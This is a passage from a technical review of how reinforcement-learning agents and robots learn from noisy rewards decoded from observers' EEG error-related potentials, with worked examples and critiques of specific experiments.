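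Their algorithm, LinUCB, keeps a matrix *A* and a vector *v* for each action. At first *A* is the identity matrix and *v* is zero. For a gesture *x*, it gives each action the score

$$\theta^{\top}x + c\sqrt{x^{\top}A^{-1}x}, \qquad \theta = A^{-1}v$$

The first part predicts the reward from past trials. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the robot tries the action in more trials with similar gestures. The robot takes the action with the highest score, receives the reward *r*, and adds *xx*ᵀ to *A* and *rx* to *v*.

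Suppose the context is the single number *x* = 1. An action that has earned rewards of 1, 1, −0.25 and 1 has *A* = 5 and *v* = 2.75, which gives a predicted reward of 0.55. With *c* = 1 the bonus is 0.45, so the score is just under 1.00. An untried action has a prediction of 0 and a bonus of 1, so its score is 1 and the robot tries it next.

Kim and colleagues gave a reward of +1 only if two time windows after the same movement both showed no error, and −0.25 otherwise. If the windows were independent, each with a false-alarm rate *a* of 0.2 and a miss rate *b* of 0.3, this rule would raise the false-alarm rate to 0.36 and lower the miss rate to 0.09. That would raise 1 − *a* − *b* only from 0.50 to 0.55, and the actual gain is probably smaller because windows from the same half-second or so share much of their noise.

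LinUCB works if the false rewards vary randomly around an average that depends only on the gesture and the action. A task with a few clearly different movements probably comes close to this. Boredom violates the assumption because it weakens the person's response over a session, while LinUCB weights old and new trials equally. Bandits also face noise in the context. If the sensor records a left gesture as "right" and the robot moves left, the person sees nothing wrong, and the robot learns to move left when the sensor records "right". Even a perfect decoder cannot prevent this, although a false alarm would cancel it by chance.

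### Voting and corrected rewards

The simplest remedy for a noisy label is to ask again. If each reading is right 70 per cent of the time and the readings are independent, a majority of five is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.84$$

If each vote is 60 per cent accurate, the majority of five is correct only 68 per cent of the time. In either case, the observer has to watch five times as many movements. Q-learning already averages repeated rewards, so voting is most useful when a system needs one reliable label, for instance to train another model.

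Repeated brain responses from one person are not independent. An observer who sees the same wrong move five times comes to expect it, and the later responses may be weaker. Repetition also doesn't help with errors that people usually overlook. At a miss rate of 0.9, a majority vote over five responses labels the wrong move correct 99 per cent of the time. Using several observers would reduce the noise peculiar to each person, but it would not solve the problem of errors that are hard for everyone to see.

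If the error rates are known, software can correct the reward instead. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward. For rewards of +1 and −1, the surrogates are

$$\hat r_{\text{no error}} = \frac{1+a-b}{1-a-b}, \qquad \hat r_{\text{error}} = -\frac{1-a+b}{1-a-b}$$

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, "no error" gives a reward of +1.8 and "error" gives −2.2. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 2.2 = +1.0 for a correct action and 0.3 × 1.8 − 0.7 × 2.2 = −1.0 for a wrong one. This removes the offset and the incentive to take detours.

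The correction adds no information. In this example, it doubles the gap but also the random spread of the rewards, so the agent needs as many tries as before to tell the two actions apart. Wang, Liu and Li show that the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy grows no faster than 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)². They also suggest mixing the observed and corrected rewards, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

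The method requires flip rates to be the same in every state, and the maze data suggest that those of brain signals are not. After the correction, the overlooked move, with its miss rate of 0.9, would still earn more than the correct move (+1.4 versus +1.0). Rates measured during calibration may also be out of date. If the true miss rate has risen to 0.5, wrong actions average −0.2 instead of −1.0, so the offset returns.

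When the rates are unknown, Wang, Liu and Li estimate them from repeated rewards for the same state and action. They treat the combined reward as correct and count how often individual rewards differ from it. This also fails when observers consistently overlook an error, because the repeated rewards agree on the wrong answer. A better estimation method would not solve the problem in general. Wang, Liu and Li cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that any agent can be misled without some assumption about how the rewards are corrupted.

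*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the noise model to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals, and it covers noise that changes which policy is best. The interval model suits a graded error probability better than a single flip rate does, but the chance of a reward moving from one interval to another still depends on the true reward and not on the state.

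### Weighting by confidence

A fixed reward of −1 for every detected error does not reflect how certain the detection is. A reward of 0.5 − *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability that an epoch follows an error, is −0.05 when *p* is 0.55 and −0.45 when *p* is 0.95, so less certain detections change the policy less. This approach requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that nine in ten epochs with *p* = 0.9 should follow an error.

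Decoders often fall short of this in new users, as the misplaced thresholds in leave-one-subject-out tests show. Changes in the error rate also distort the probabilities. Suppose errors make up 20 per cent of the calibration data and an epoch gets *p* = 0.5. The prior odds of an error were 1 to 4, so the EEG evidence must favour an error by 4 to 1. For an untrained agent that errs half the time, the same evidence should give *p* = 0.8. Once the agent errs on only 5 per cent of its actions, the evidence should give *p* = 0.17. A decoder that keeps reporting 0.5 therefore understates the probability of an error at first and overstates it later. Software could correct *p* using the current error rate, but that rate would have to be estimated too.

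High decoder confidence also does not rule out errors caused by inattention. If the observer was looking elsewhere when the agent made a mistake, the epoch may resemble a typical response to a correct action, and the decoder will label the mistake as correct with high confidence.

### Leaving the task reward in charge

Potential-based shaping makes the strongest guarantee and needs no assumption about the noise. The designer gives each state a score Φ, called its potential, and adds the change in score to the task's own reward:

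$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential Φ rises by 1 with each square towards the target and γ is 1. A step forward earns +1 and a step back −1, so the added rewards for a detour that returns to its starting square sum to zero. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. If all final states have a potential of zero, misread brain responses would slow learning, but the added rewards could not change which policy is best, even if Φ were badly wrong.

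Xu and colleagues point out that designers usually must specify the potential in advance. One could instead fit a score for each state to decoded brain responses and use it as the potential. Adding 0.5 − *p* after each action is not potential-based shaping, because that reward depends on the observer's reaction to the action and may not cancel out when the agent returns to the same state.

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it can help an agent learn an existing goal faster but cannot teach it a new one. For example, Kim wants a robot arm to keep a comfortable distance from obstacles, even if its path is longer. If the task reward does not account for this distance, the shorter path remains optimal whatever signals the observer's brain produces.

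### Getting more from few labels

A table of values treats every state separately, which wastes labels. Xu and colleagues instead fit a neural network to a small set of labels and let it supply rewards for states that nobody has watched. The procedure has five steps:

1. A search program generates 10 or 20 complete runs of the game, balancing moves that look good against moves it has rarely tried.
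2. A person watches them, and the decoder labels every move.
3. The network learns a value *Q*(*s*,*a*) for each move. The labels fit best if the observer would probably have made the moves that drew no error response and would probably have avoided the others. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(*Q*/τ), where τ sets how strongly the observer prefers better moves.
4. A second network learns a correction *t*(*s*) for each state, partly from unlabelled moves. This smooths the values between neighbouring states.
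5. The agent receives an extra reward, the difference between the corrected value of its move and the discounted value of the best move available next.

The weight on this extra reward is 3*e*^(−*n*/80) in episode *n*. It falls to 1.1 after 80 episodes and 0.02 after 400, so the task reward determines the later stages of learning.

This method tolerates scattered false labels because it uses labels from similar states to correct them. It does not remove a bias shared by all similar states, such as when observers overlook the same kind of error throughout the maze. The formula also assumes that the observer's move probabilities add up to 1 in each state. If two moves are equally good, neither can have a probability above 0.5, although a person might consider both entirely correct.

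Akinola and colleagues also fit a small network to decoded labels but do not use it as a reward. The network predicts whether the observer will approve of an action, and a policy picks the action with the highest predicted approval. Offsets in the predictions do no harm because the policy compares actions within one state and does not sum predictions over time. A second agent then learns from the sparse task reward. In early episodes it often follows the brain-trained policy, which is more likely than random movement to reach the goal, and it gradually stops doing so. False labels can therefore misdirect exploration, but they do not change the task reward. The brain-trained policy only has to reach the goal more often than random movement would, which is a modest requirement given that the decoders were 55 to 75 per cent accurate.

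Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, added a way to choose which actions the person should judge. For each action, their network estimates an amount of evidence that it is good, *g*, and an amount that it is bad, *h*. The probability that the action is good and the confidence in that estimate are

$$\hat p = \frac{g+1}{g+h+2}, \qquad c = \frac{g+h}{g+h+2}$$

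With no evidence, the probability is 0.5 and the confidence is 0. With *g* = 6 and *h* = 2, the probability is 0.7 and the confidence is 0.8. If the confidence is above a threshold, the simulated robot moves on at full speed. Otherwise it slows down so that the person can see the move and the decoder can read the response.

The system also keeps a "purified" store of labels that agree with the network's confident predictions, and trains on these alongside the full set. This works if true labels outnumber false ones for each kind of action. If observers usually miss a certain kind of error, most of its labels are false, so the store keeps those and leaves out the few correct ones. Choosing queries may also weaken the signal, because the agent asks mostly about moves it is unsure about. The person then sees a higher proportion of errors, and frequent errors evoke weaker responses.

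The person can also judge whole stretches of behaviour. Poole and Lee describe a method by Luo and colleagues in which someone watches two short clips and silently decides which is better. The computer then selects one, which should evoke an ErrP if the person preferred the other. A model learns a reward for each step such that clips with higher total rewards are more likely to be preferred. The miss rate should vary less than it does between a robot's movements, because the ErrP always follows the same kind of event, a wrong selection on a screen. Adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the difference between the totals of two equally long clips, so the constant cannot be learned from these comparisons. The designer has to set it before using the reward in episodes of varying length.

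*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) removes the observer from the learning loop. A network learns to predict the EEG response from images of a driving scene, and its predicted probability becomes part of the reward. This lets the agent train indefinitely, but the network's errors will also affect the reward, with no observer present to react to them.

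### Changing values, replay or the policy

A brain signal can guide an agent without being part of its reward. Besides reward shaping, Poole and Lee describe value shaping, which adds the feedback to *Q*, and policy shaping, which affects only the choice of action. One form of policy shaping picks the action with the highest *Q*(*s*,*a*) + β*h*(*s*,*a*), where *h* is now the feedback and β its weight. False labels do not enter the stored values, so the designer can later set β to zero and keep what the agent has learned from the task.

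Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, compared three ways of using a decoded fNIRS signal to train an agent that stores and replays past steps. The signal could change a step's reward, its Q-value or its priority, which determines how often the agent replays it. Each adjustment depended on the decoder's confidence and on the typical size of the quantity being changed. Changing Q-values helped most, changing priorities helped modestly, and changing rewards made almost no difference.

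They suggest that Q-values influence the policy most directly. The size of the adjustment may also matter. Adding a number to the target of a Q-value update is algebraically the same as adding it to the reward, but Q-values sum many future rewards and are usually larger, so an adjustment scaled to them is larger too. Comparing adjustments of equal size would settle the question. An advantage of priorities is that a false label changes how often the agent trains on a step but not the recorded outcome.

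The choice of entry point also depends on what the signal measures. COACH, a method for explicit feedback that Poole and Lee review, treats feedback as an advantage: how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour. It changes the policy parameters θ in proportion to the feedback,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,h\,\nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

so positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Praise may fade once the agent behaves well, because by then a good action is no better than usual. An ordinary reward should not fade in this way. If observers react mainly to departures from what they have come to expect of the robot, their brain responses may fit COACH's assumption better than that of Q-learning. The fit would still be imperfect, since an advantage has a sign and a response to surprise may not.

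## Robots and cursors that learn live from an observer's EEG

Live experiments are the most direct test of brain signals as reward, because the observer's reactions change the agent's behavior, which then affects the observer's next reactions. A decoder that works on EEG recorded while people watched a pre-programmed robot could fail in a live experiment.

### Correcting an action and learning from it

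Many systems that detect error-related potentials (ErrPs) use them to change a single action, without learning from them. In 2017 Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had a robot arm place objects on the left or right while a person watched. When the decoder detected an error, the robot switched to the other side. Kim and colleagues point out that this works only with two options. With three, detecting an error would rule out one option without showing which of the other two was right.

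Even with two options, switching has a ceiling. Let *q* be the share of trials in which the robot first picks the right side, and let the decoder classify both errors and correct actions accurately with probability *A*. A right choice stays right if the decoder passes it, and a wrong choice becomes right if the decoder flags it. The final success rate is

$$qA + (1-q)A = A$$

Correction with a 70 per cent accurate decoder therefore raises the accuracy of a robot that is right half the time to 70 per cent, but it also lowers the accuracy of a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time to 70 per cent. It doesn't change the robot's error rate on the next trial. A learner can combine many 70 per cent accurate labels for the same choice and be right nearly every time, so learning can succeed with decoders that are too inaccurate for correction. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues improved detection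 by also decoding the observer's reaction to the decoder's own mistakes.

Other forms of correction can also mask poor detection of the brain signal. In the drilling task that Achanccaray and colleagues review, the full system reached the correct target 97.3 per cent of the time, although ErrP detection was only about 54 per cent accurate. The supervisor also corrected the robot with hand gestures, which the system read from muscle activity, and these probably accounted for most of the successful corrections.

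### Reaching a target

Chavarriaga and Millán's 2010 study came close to live learning, but the cursor did not adapt while people watched. As Fidêncio and colleagues describe it, six people watched a cursor step left or right among 20 positions, and a program learned from the recordings afterwards. Each time the decoder detected an error, the program lowered the probability of that move given the target's location. The probability of the correct move approached 1 after about 50 steps. An earlier version with three people and three positions had needed about 40 steps, so the extra positions slowed learning only slightly.

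The same year, Iturrate's group trained a simulated arm live from observers' EEG. The arm could move to any of five positions, and each of the two observers secretly chose one as the target. The reward was −1 for a large error, −0.5 for a small error and +1 for a correct choice. The arm settled on the right target in 92 per cent of runs for one observer, taking about 70 steps, and in 75 per cent for the other, taking about 100. The group had calibrated the decoder with the central position as the target, but the second observer chose the far-left position, which Fidêncio and colleagues suspect made decoding harder.

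The same group's 2015 experiments (Iturrate et al.) are much more convincing. Twelve people each taught a cursor, a simulated arm and a real arm, on separate days. The device had 100 moves per run to learn one target, and each time it reached the target, the program moved it to a random position at least two steps away. The three devices reached the target 12 to 13 times per run on average, compared with about 2.3 times for a device that moved at random. By the end, the cursor took 1.19 times as many steps as the shortest route, and the arms took about twice as many. Some of the extra steps came from exploration, because a fifth of the moves remained random throughout.

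A live decoder might succeed for the wrong reason, for example by detecting which way the observer's eyes moved. Iturrate and colleagues tested this by using the same classifier to distinguish directions of movement instead of errors, and its accuracy was 49 to 52 per cent, no better than chance. They had calibrated the arm decoders only with targets at the top and bottom. When they moved the target to the left or right, the real arm reached it 12.5 times per run, about as often as it reached the top and bottom ones.

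Decoding accuracy also stayed level during a run, although the agent made fewer errors as it learned. This is reassuring, but a run with an arm lasted only five or six minutes and each new target reset the agent to random behaviour, so the observers had little time to get used to an error the agent kept repeating.

An agent can learn faster if it starts with a list of possible goals. In another experiment, Iturrate's group calculated the best route to every square of a 5-by-5 grid in advance, so the system only had to identify the target square from four observers' brain responses. The cursor reached the target in 21 to 25 steps, while a random walk would have taken about 150.

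A list of candidate targets can also replace the calibration session. Software can label every past move as right or wrong for each candidate target. The labels from the true target should best match the differences in the EEG, so the software can identify the target and train the decoder at the same time. Eight people tested this method, and the cursor reached its first target after 165 steps on average. In a simulation of the same people with ordinary calibration, it took 306 steps, including the calibration. But the cursor went to 1.5 wrong targets per person with the new method, compared with 0.1 after ordinary calibration.

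Less accurate decoders produce weaker results. Schiatti's group had eight people watch a robot on a grid of the same size, with two possible targets and a decoder that was about 60 per cent accurate. The robot identified the correct target on 60 to 80 per cent of steps, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

In most of these experiments, people were told to judge every move, so they may have silently thought "wrong" on purpose, which would make the signal less involuntary than it appears. Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* by steering a cursor with the reactions of people who did not know they were influencing it. A press article, innovations-report's *Brain-Computer Interface*, compares the participants to children in a party game who call out "hot" or "cold" as a player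 moves towards or away from a hidden object. The participants had no reason to send the computer a message, so deliberate signalling is an unlikely explanation. A system that works this way could also collect evaluations that people have not chosen to give.

### Gestures and false rewards

In the 2017 experiments by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm had to learn which of three movements to make in response to each of three hand gestures. Seven people taught a simulated arm and seven taught a real one, with two people doing both. The simulated arm responded correctly to 89 per cent of 90 gestures and the real arm to 92 per cent of 60, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

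Before each session, Kim and colleagues trained the arm's algorithm, LinUCB, on another person's gestures, three times per gesture, with perfect simulated feedback, so the arm did not start from guesses. The simulated arm made significantly fewer errors in the second half of the session than in the first. But an arm with useless rewards could also make fewer errors later on, because LinUCB explores less with practice and would rely more on its pre-training. The fair comparison would be with the same pre-trained arm receiving random rewards, which the article does not report.

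The real arm's results suggest that pre-training mattered. For two people, the decoder missed about half of the errors (three of six and three of seven), yet the arm still responded correctly to 90 and 88 per cent of their gestures, close to its best score of 93 per cent with anyone. Kim and colleagues found a strong correlation (magnitude 0.90) between the decoder's sensitivity and the arm's performance, but the arm made only four to seven errors per person. The decoder's balanced accuracy of 90 per cent is also limited evidence, because there were only 34 errors to detect across all seven people.

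False rewards affected the simulated arm more visibly. One person's decoder wrongly flagged 27 per cent of correct movements as errors but missed no actual errors, and the arm made six errors. Another person's decoder wrongly flagged 21 per cent and missed two errors, and the arm made 19 errors. Kim and colleagues conclude that misses do more harm than false alarms, especially when the two occur together. A miss gives a wrong movement the full reward of 1, while a false alarm only gives a correct movement 0.

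The combination can mislead LinUCB. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one gesture and two possible movements, and that the uncertainty bonus has a weight of 2, the value Kim and colleagues used.

| Trial | Movement | Decoder | Reward | New score: wrong movement | New score: correct movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Misses the error | 1 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Correct | False alarm | 0 | 1.91 | 1.41 |
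| 3 | Wrong | Detects the error | 0 | 1.49 | 1.41 |
| 4 | Wrong | Detects the error | 0 | 1.25 | 1.41 |

The robot always picks the movement with the higher score. After the decoder makes one miss and one false alarm, the robot makes two more errors, even though the decoder makes no further mistakes.

The differences between people are still based on very few missed errors. A third person's decoder missed only one error and flagged 17 per cent of correct movements, but the arm made 13 errors. A fourth person saw 11 errors, which Kim and colleagues blame on poor gesture recognition. People therefore needed more trials for at least two reasons: unreliable decoding of brain responses and unreliable recording of gestures.

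The 2020 follow-up separates the effect of pre-training from that of the brain signal. Eight people taught the arm three gestures and then, after a sound, added a fourth. According to Fidêncio and colleagues, the arm chose the wrong movement on about 10 per cent of trials with pre-training and about 30 per cent without it. Guessing among three movements would be wrong 67 per cent of the time, so the arm without pre-training clearly learned from decoded brain responses, though Kim and colleagues report that this failed for one person. When people introduced the fourth gesture, errors rose slightly for the pre-trained arm but kept falling for the other arm, which had spent longer practising the first three gestures. That extra practice may have helped.

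The follow-up also examined wrongly recorded gestures, which can teach the robot a wrong pairing even when the decoder makes no mistake. These errors came partly from natural behaviour, as hands drifted out of the sensor's range and some people changed their gestures without noticing. For example, they first signalled "right" with an open hand but later closed it before finishing, so the gesture resembled "forward". The agent's reward can therefore become less accurate during a session even if the person's brain responses and the decoder stay the same.

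### Learning a personal preference

It is harder to write a reward for keeping a robot the right distance from a wine glass than for reaching a marked target, because people differ in how much risk they accept. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, tried to learn this distance from 13 people's brain responses. Two settings determined the arm's path: the safety margin around the glass and how strongly the arm reacted to it.

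They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of behaviour. Each path the arm took was an example weighted by 1 − *p*, where *p* was the decoded probability of an error, so a path with *p* = 0.1 counted nine times as much as one with *p* = 0.9. The inferred reward was highest in a ring around the glass, and the ring moved towards the more heavily weighted paths. After three or five paths with random settings, the software calculated new settings and kept updating them.

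People could make the arm swerve away from the glass by releasing a joystick if they expected a collision. Eight people did this on 60 of 224 paths with random settings and 9 of 336 paths with learned settings. In a harder task, five people used the arm to pick up and place objects among several obstacles, and corrections fell from 41 of 192 paths to 24 of 320.

This is a large improvement over random settings, but an arm with a fixed, generous safety margin might have needed as few corrections. Another useful control would have given every path the same weight, to test whether the brain signal improved the result. There is some evidence that the arm learned individual preferences. The learned settings were closer to those each person had accepted during calibration than to those they had corrected, and one person's arm consistently passed closer to the glass than another's. However, the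 preferred settings overlapped across the group.

Iwane, Porssut and colleagues (2024), in *Customizing the human-avatar mapping based on EEG error related potentials*, studied people's preference for a single setting, the strength of assistance in virtual reality. Thirty-seven people reached for a moving target while software pulled their avatar's hand towards it. A gentle pull makes the task easier, but a strong one can make the avatar stop feeling like one's own body. The learner chose among 17 pull strengths from 0 to 10 and took 70 to 84 trials on average to settle on one.

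With personal decoders, the learned strength averaged 1.96 in one group and 1.94 in another. People in these groups typically began to notice the pull at 1.2 to 1.4 and to reject the avatar's body at 2.2 to 2.8, so the learned setting was noticeable but usually acceptable. A third group saved about 90 minutes of calibration by using a decoder trained on the first two groups. Their learned strengths averaged 3.93 and 2.95, depending on the decoding method, but they began to reject the avatar's body at about 2.2. The difference was not statistically significant, but the setting was probably too strong for many of them.

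The calibration may have influenced the result for the first two groups. Iwane and colleagues trained the personal decoders to distinguish no pull from pulls of 3, 5, 7 and 10. If the brain response grows steadily with the pull, the decoder's output will switch from "no error" to "error" somewhere between 0 and 3, even for a person who would tolerate a pull of 4. A learned strength near 2 could therefore partly reflect the choice of training levels. The researchers could test this by calibrating with different levels and seeing whether the learned strength changes.

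### How much the agents had to learn

The tasks were small, as the table shows. "Judged actions" means those the agent used for learning after calibration.

| Experiment | People | What the agent chose | Decoder accuracy | Judged actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Iturrate and colleagues | 12 | 2 moves in 9 positions | 74% | 100 per target |
| Simulated and real arm, Iturrate and colleagues | 12 | 4 moves in 13 positions | 73% and 74% | 100 per target |
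| Simulated and real arm with gestures, Kim and colleagues | 7 each | 3 movements for 3 gestures | 91% and 90% (balanced) | 90 and 60 |
| Added gesture, Kim and colleagues | 8 | 4 movements for 4 gestures | 87% | 90 or 120 |
| Obstacle clearance, Batzianoulis and colleagues | 13 | 2 continuous settings | 70% during movement | 3 or 5, then updates |
| Avatar, Iwane and colleagues | 37 | 17 strengths of pull | Above chance (balanced) | 70–84 on average |

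Information theory gives a limit on how much such sessions can teach. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. If a decoder answers only yes or no and is right with probability *A*, each judgement provides at most

$$C = 1 + A\log_2 A + (1-A)\log_2(1-A)$$

bits. At 75 per cent accuracy this is 0.19 bits, so 100 judgements provide at most 19. Identifying one target among 13 positions takes 3.7 bits, which is well within the limit. Specifying one of four moves separately for each of the 13 positions would take 26 bits, which is beyond it. The arms could still learn good routes because many positions have more than one good move and they did not need to master positions they rarely visited.

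At 60 per cent accuracy, a judgement provides at most 0.03 bits. An hour with one judgement every three seconds would yield about 35 bits, compared with about 230 bits at 75 per cent. A graded error probability can carry somewhat more information than a yes or no. Even so, learning a complex skill would require either very long sessions or an agent that already has most of the skill and needs the observer only to choose between a few versions of it.

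Recent work has not clearly moved beyond these small tasks. Achanccaray and colleagues searched four databases in October 2025 for studies of ErrPs in human-robot collaboration. Among the 13 laboratory studies they included, those in which a robot learned live came from Kim's gesture experiments, Schiatti's grid and a guessing game, all of which Fidêncio and colleagues had already described in 2022. The search was narrow and missed the obstacle experiment by Batzianoulis and colleagues, so it may also have missed newer live studies. Other recent research concentrates on detection. For example, Fava, Villani and Sabattini (2025), in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, tested classifiers across people and tasks on existing recordings, with no agent learning from the output.

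### Comparison with a button press

A robot may be able to learn from a person's brain signals but still learn better from button presses. Iturrate and colleagues compared their agents with random movement and random rewards, which shows that the decoded responses were useful but not that they were more useful than key presses. An error-free button press could provide one bit of information, about five times as much as a brain response decoded with 75 per cent accuracy.

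In Ehrlich and Cheng's guessing game, a humanoid robot secretly chose one of three objects and looked around at the objects and the person, who then guessed its choice. When the person guessed wrongly and the decoder detected an ErrP, the robot changed its pattern of looking. Decoding was 81.8 per cent accurate, and correct guesses rose from chance to 70–90 per cent within 10 to 40 trials. The study also included a version with key presses for comparison. Fidêncio and colleagues report that this version gave no sign that explicit feedback was necessary, but the researchers had too little data from it for a proper analysis. The person was also learning to read the robot, so the decoded signal was not the only possible cause of the improvement. The robot did not strictly need the signal either, because it could compare the person's guess with its own choice.

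In the avatar experiment, the algorithm settled on average pulls of 1.96 and 1.94 when it used personal brain decoders. These are almost the same as the 1.93 it reached in an earlier study by Iwane and colleagues, which used people's explicit answers. This agreement between group averages does not show that brain responses and answers would lead to the same setting for any one person. The brain-signal groups also answered two questions after every reach, so the experiment did not test whether the method works when people are not constantly evaluating the avatar.

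In the experiment with the robot arm and the wine glass, Batzianoulis and colleagues calibrated each EEG decoder on about 400 movements, using joystick releases to label the errors, and scored it against later releases. The joystick was therefore the more accurate signal by definition. It was also faster, because the decoder typically detected an error 0.76 seconds after the release. The learning algorithm used only the arm's paths and the decoded probabilities, but it could have used the releases instead.

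The researchers wanted the method to work for people who cannot operate a joystick, so they ran a control experiment in which participants watched while someone else held it. Participants reported afterwards which paths they disliked. Their EEG responses to those paths did not differ significantly from those of people who released the joystick themselves, and the two average waves were similar in shape (correlation 0.87). The response therefore does not seem to depend on the hand movement. Calibration without a joystick would still need another source of labels, such as answers given after each path.

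The comparison with a button matters less for people with severe paralysis, but almost none of them have taken part in the live learning experiments. Only one of the experiments that Fidêncio and colleagues reviewed included a patient. Roset's group tested a system on one healthy person and one person with a spinal cord injury. The system learned to turn brain signals for hand movements into commands to open or close a device, with ErrPs as its reward. Over four sessions on different days, its accuracy rose from chance towards 68.8 per cent for the healthy person and 64.2 per cent for the patient. When the group stopped the learning and kept the previous session's settings, accuracy started above chance but fell below 60 per cent.

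## Deep reinforcement learning from few or recorded brain labels

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of values. This lets the agent handle continuous quantities, such as the joint angles of an arm, but it usually needs far more practice. The simulated arm in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* trained for 150,000 steps. Xu and colleagues and Akinola and colleagues both chose a pace of one step every 1.5 seconds for their observers. At that pace, a person would need more than 62 hours to watch all 150,000 steps.

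Researchers have tried to get round this by fitting a reward model to a few labelled runs, by using brain feedback only to guide early exploration, and by replaying EEG recorded for another purpose.

### A reward learned from a few runs

Xu and colleagues tested their reward model with five people and a 10-by-10 maze in which the game rewarded the agent only for reaching the target. They compared the model with a simpler agent that received a penalty throughout training whenever the decoder detected an error. The simpler agent used about 2,070 labels per person before it won 32 episodes in a row. The reward model used about 506, all from 20 runs that people watched before training began, which reduced the watching time from 52 minutes to 13. With brain feedback, the agent learned the maze about 2.25 times as fast as without it.

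The saving is real, but it was measured in a small maze with at most 400 combinations of square and move. The 506 labels therefore average more than one per combination, although they cluster on the squares that the runs visited. A robot with continuous joint angles has no finite set of combinations to label. The figures for the simpler agent are also partly reconstructed. Xu and colleagues averaged over ten training runs per person, but each person spent less than 15 minutes on each game, so most of that agent's labels must have come from recordings.

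Training the reward model on the same 20 runs with shuffled labels would have been a useful control. The search program that generated the runs received a reward for winning and favoured moves that had led to wins, so the runs themselves contained some information about the route. The agent without brain feedback did not have these runs.

The decoder also had to work in a maze without being given the solution, so Xu and colleagues calibrated it on another game, Catch, in which a cart moves sideways to catch a falling egg and the right move is obvious. This decoder reached an AUC of 0.81 in the maze, compared with 0.89 for one calibrated in the maze. A decoder calibrated on a third game, in which a cursor steps left or right along a line, reached only 0.69.

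Xu and colleagues also tested whether people could give feedback by pressing keys instead. They recruited workers online to mark each move of a maze agent as right or wrong, and discarded trials in which a worker had marked fewer than half the moves. When the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, workers in the remaining trials correctly marked 74 per cent of right moves and 53 per cent of wrong ones. When it moved every half second, the rates fell to 56 and 22 per cent. Decoded brain responses were about 75 per cent accurate for both kinds of move at the slower pace.

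This is some evidence that pressing keys is a poor way to label fast sequences, but the comparison put the keyboard method at a disadvantage. The keyboard group were anonymous workers at home, a quarter of whom had to be excluded at the slowest pace, while the EEG group were volunteers in a laboratory. A fairer comparison would have the same people use both methods.

### A guide for early exploration

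Akinola and colleagues used brain feedback to get a simulated wheeled robot near its goal often enough that it could then learn from the task's own reward. The robot could drive 0.3 metres forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. It received 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for a collision and lost 1 for any other step. The best route took 17 to 19 steps, and an agent making random moves almost never reached the goal.

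Each person spent 5 minutes learning the task, 20 minutes calibrating the decoder, 5 minutes testing it and 25 minutes watching the robot while a small network learned which moves they approved of. The person could then leave, and a second agent trained on the task reward. At first this agent followed the brain-trained policy in 80 per cent of episodes, and the share fell steadily to zero by halfway through training.

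The method worked for five of seven people, whose decoders were 60 to 67 per cent accurate. For the other two, whose decoders were 56 and 57 per cent accurate, the brain-trained policy was too poor to help. Simulated feedback gave a similar threshold of about 60 per cent. The boundary between the two groups is uncertain because a 5-minute test at this pace contains about 200 moves, which gives each accuracy a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

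Raw accuracy is also a doubtful measure here. If the robot picked its three moves equally often during calibration, about two thirds of its moves were wrong, so a decoder that always output "error" would be 67 per cent accurate but teach the robot nothing. The five successes are therefore better evidence that the decoders had detected a real signal than the accuracies are.

The guide only had to know roughly one route, because the goal never moved and the robot always started within a square 20 centimetres wide, which is less than one forward step.

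*Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to a simulated arm that carried a block around a wall to a target. It added a comparison with key presses, in which three people gave 1,000 labels each through EEG and three others did so through a keyboard. Each person in the keyboard group also trained a second guide with 30 per cent of their key presses reversed, to imitate a decoder's errors.

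The score in the table is the success rate weighted by path length. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful episode with a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. Each figure is an average over ten trained agents.

| Source of the labels | Final score |
|---|---|
| EEG, decoder AUC 0.77 | 0.59 |
| EEG, decoder AUC 0.65 | 0.33 |
| EEG, decoder AUC 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Keyboard, three people | 0.65, 0.62, 0.63 |
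| Keyboard with 30% reversed, same three people | 0.69, 0.48, 0.67 |
| No guide, task reward only | 0.23 |

Vukelić and colleagues conclude that brain feedback sped up learning and worked about as well as noisy key presses. But the best of the three EEG results came from a decoder that was barely better than chance. Its true AUC may have been higher, since they measured it on only 60 movements, 30 of them errors, which gives a standard error of about 0.08.

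Another possibility is that almost any guide helps. Random moves tend to cancel out, while a fixed policy, even a badly trained one, may move the block further across the workspace and occasionally past the target. Training a guide on random labels would test this. The guides in Akinola's two failures did not help, which is evidence against this explanation, but the task was different.

The final score is a crude measure of label quality. In the keyboard results, reversing 30 per cent of the labels raised the score for two of the three people. Because the task reward eventually corrects for poor guidance, label quality should mainly affect how soon the agent starts to succeed. The agents with accurate keyboard labels did reach the target earlier in training than the others, though by long routes at first.

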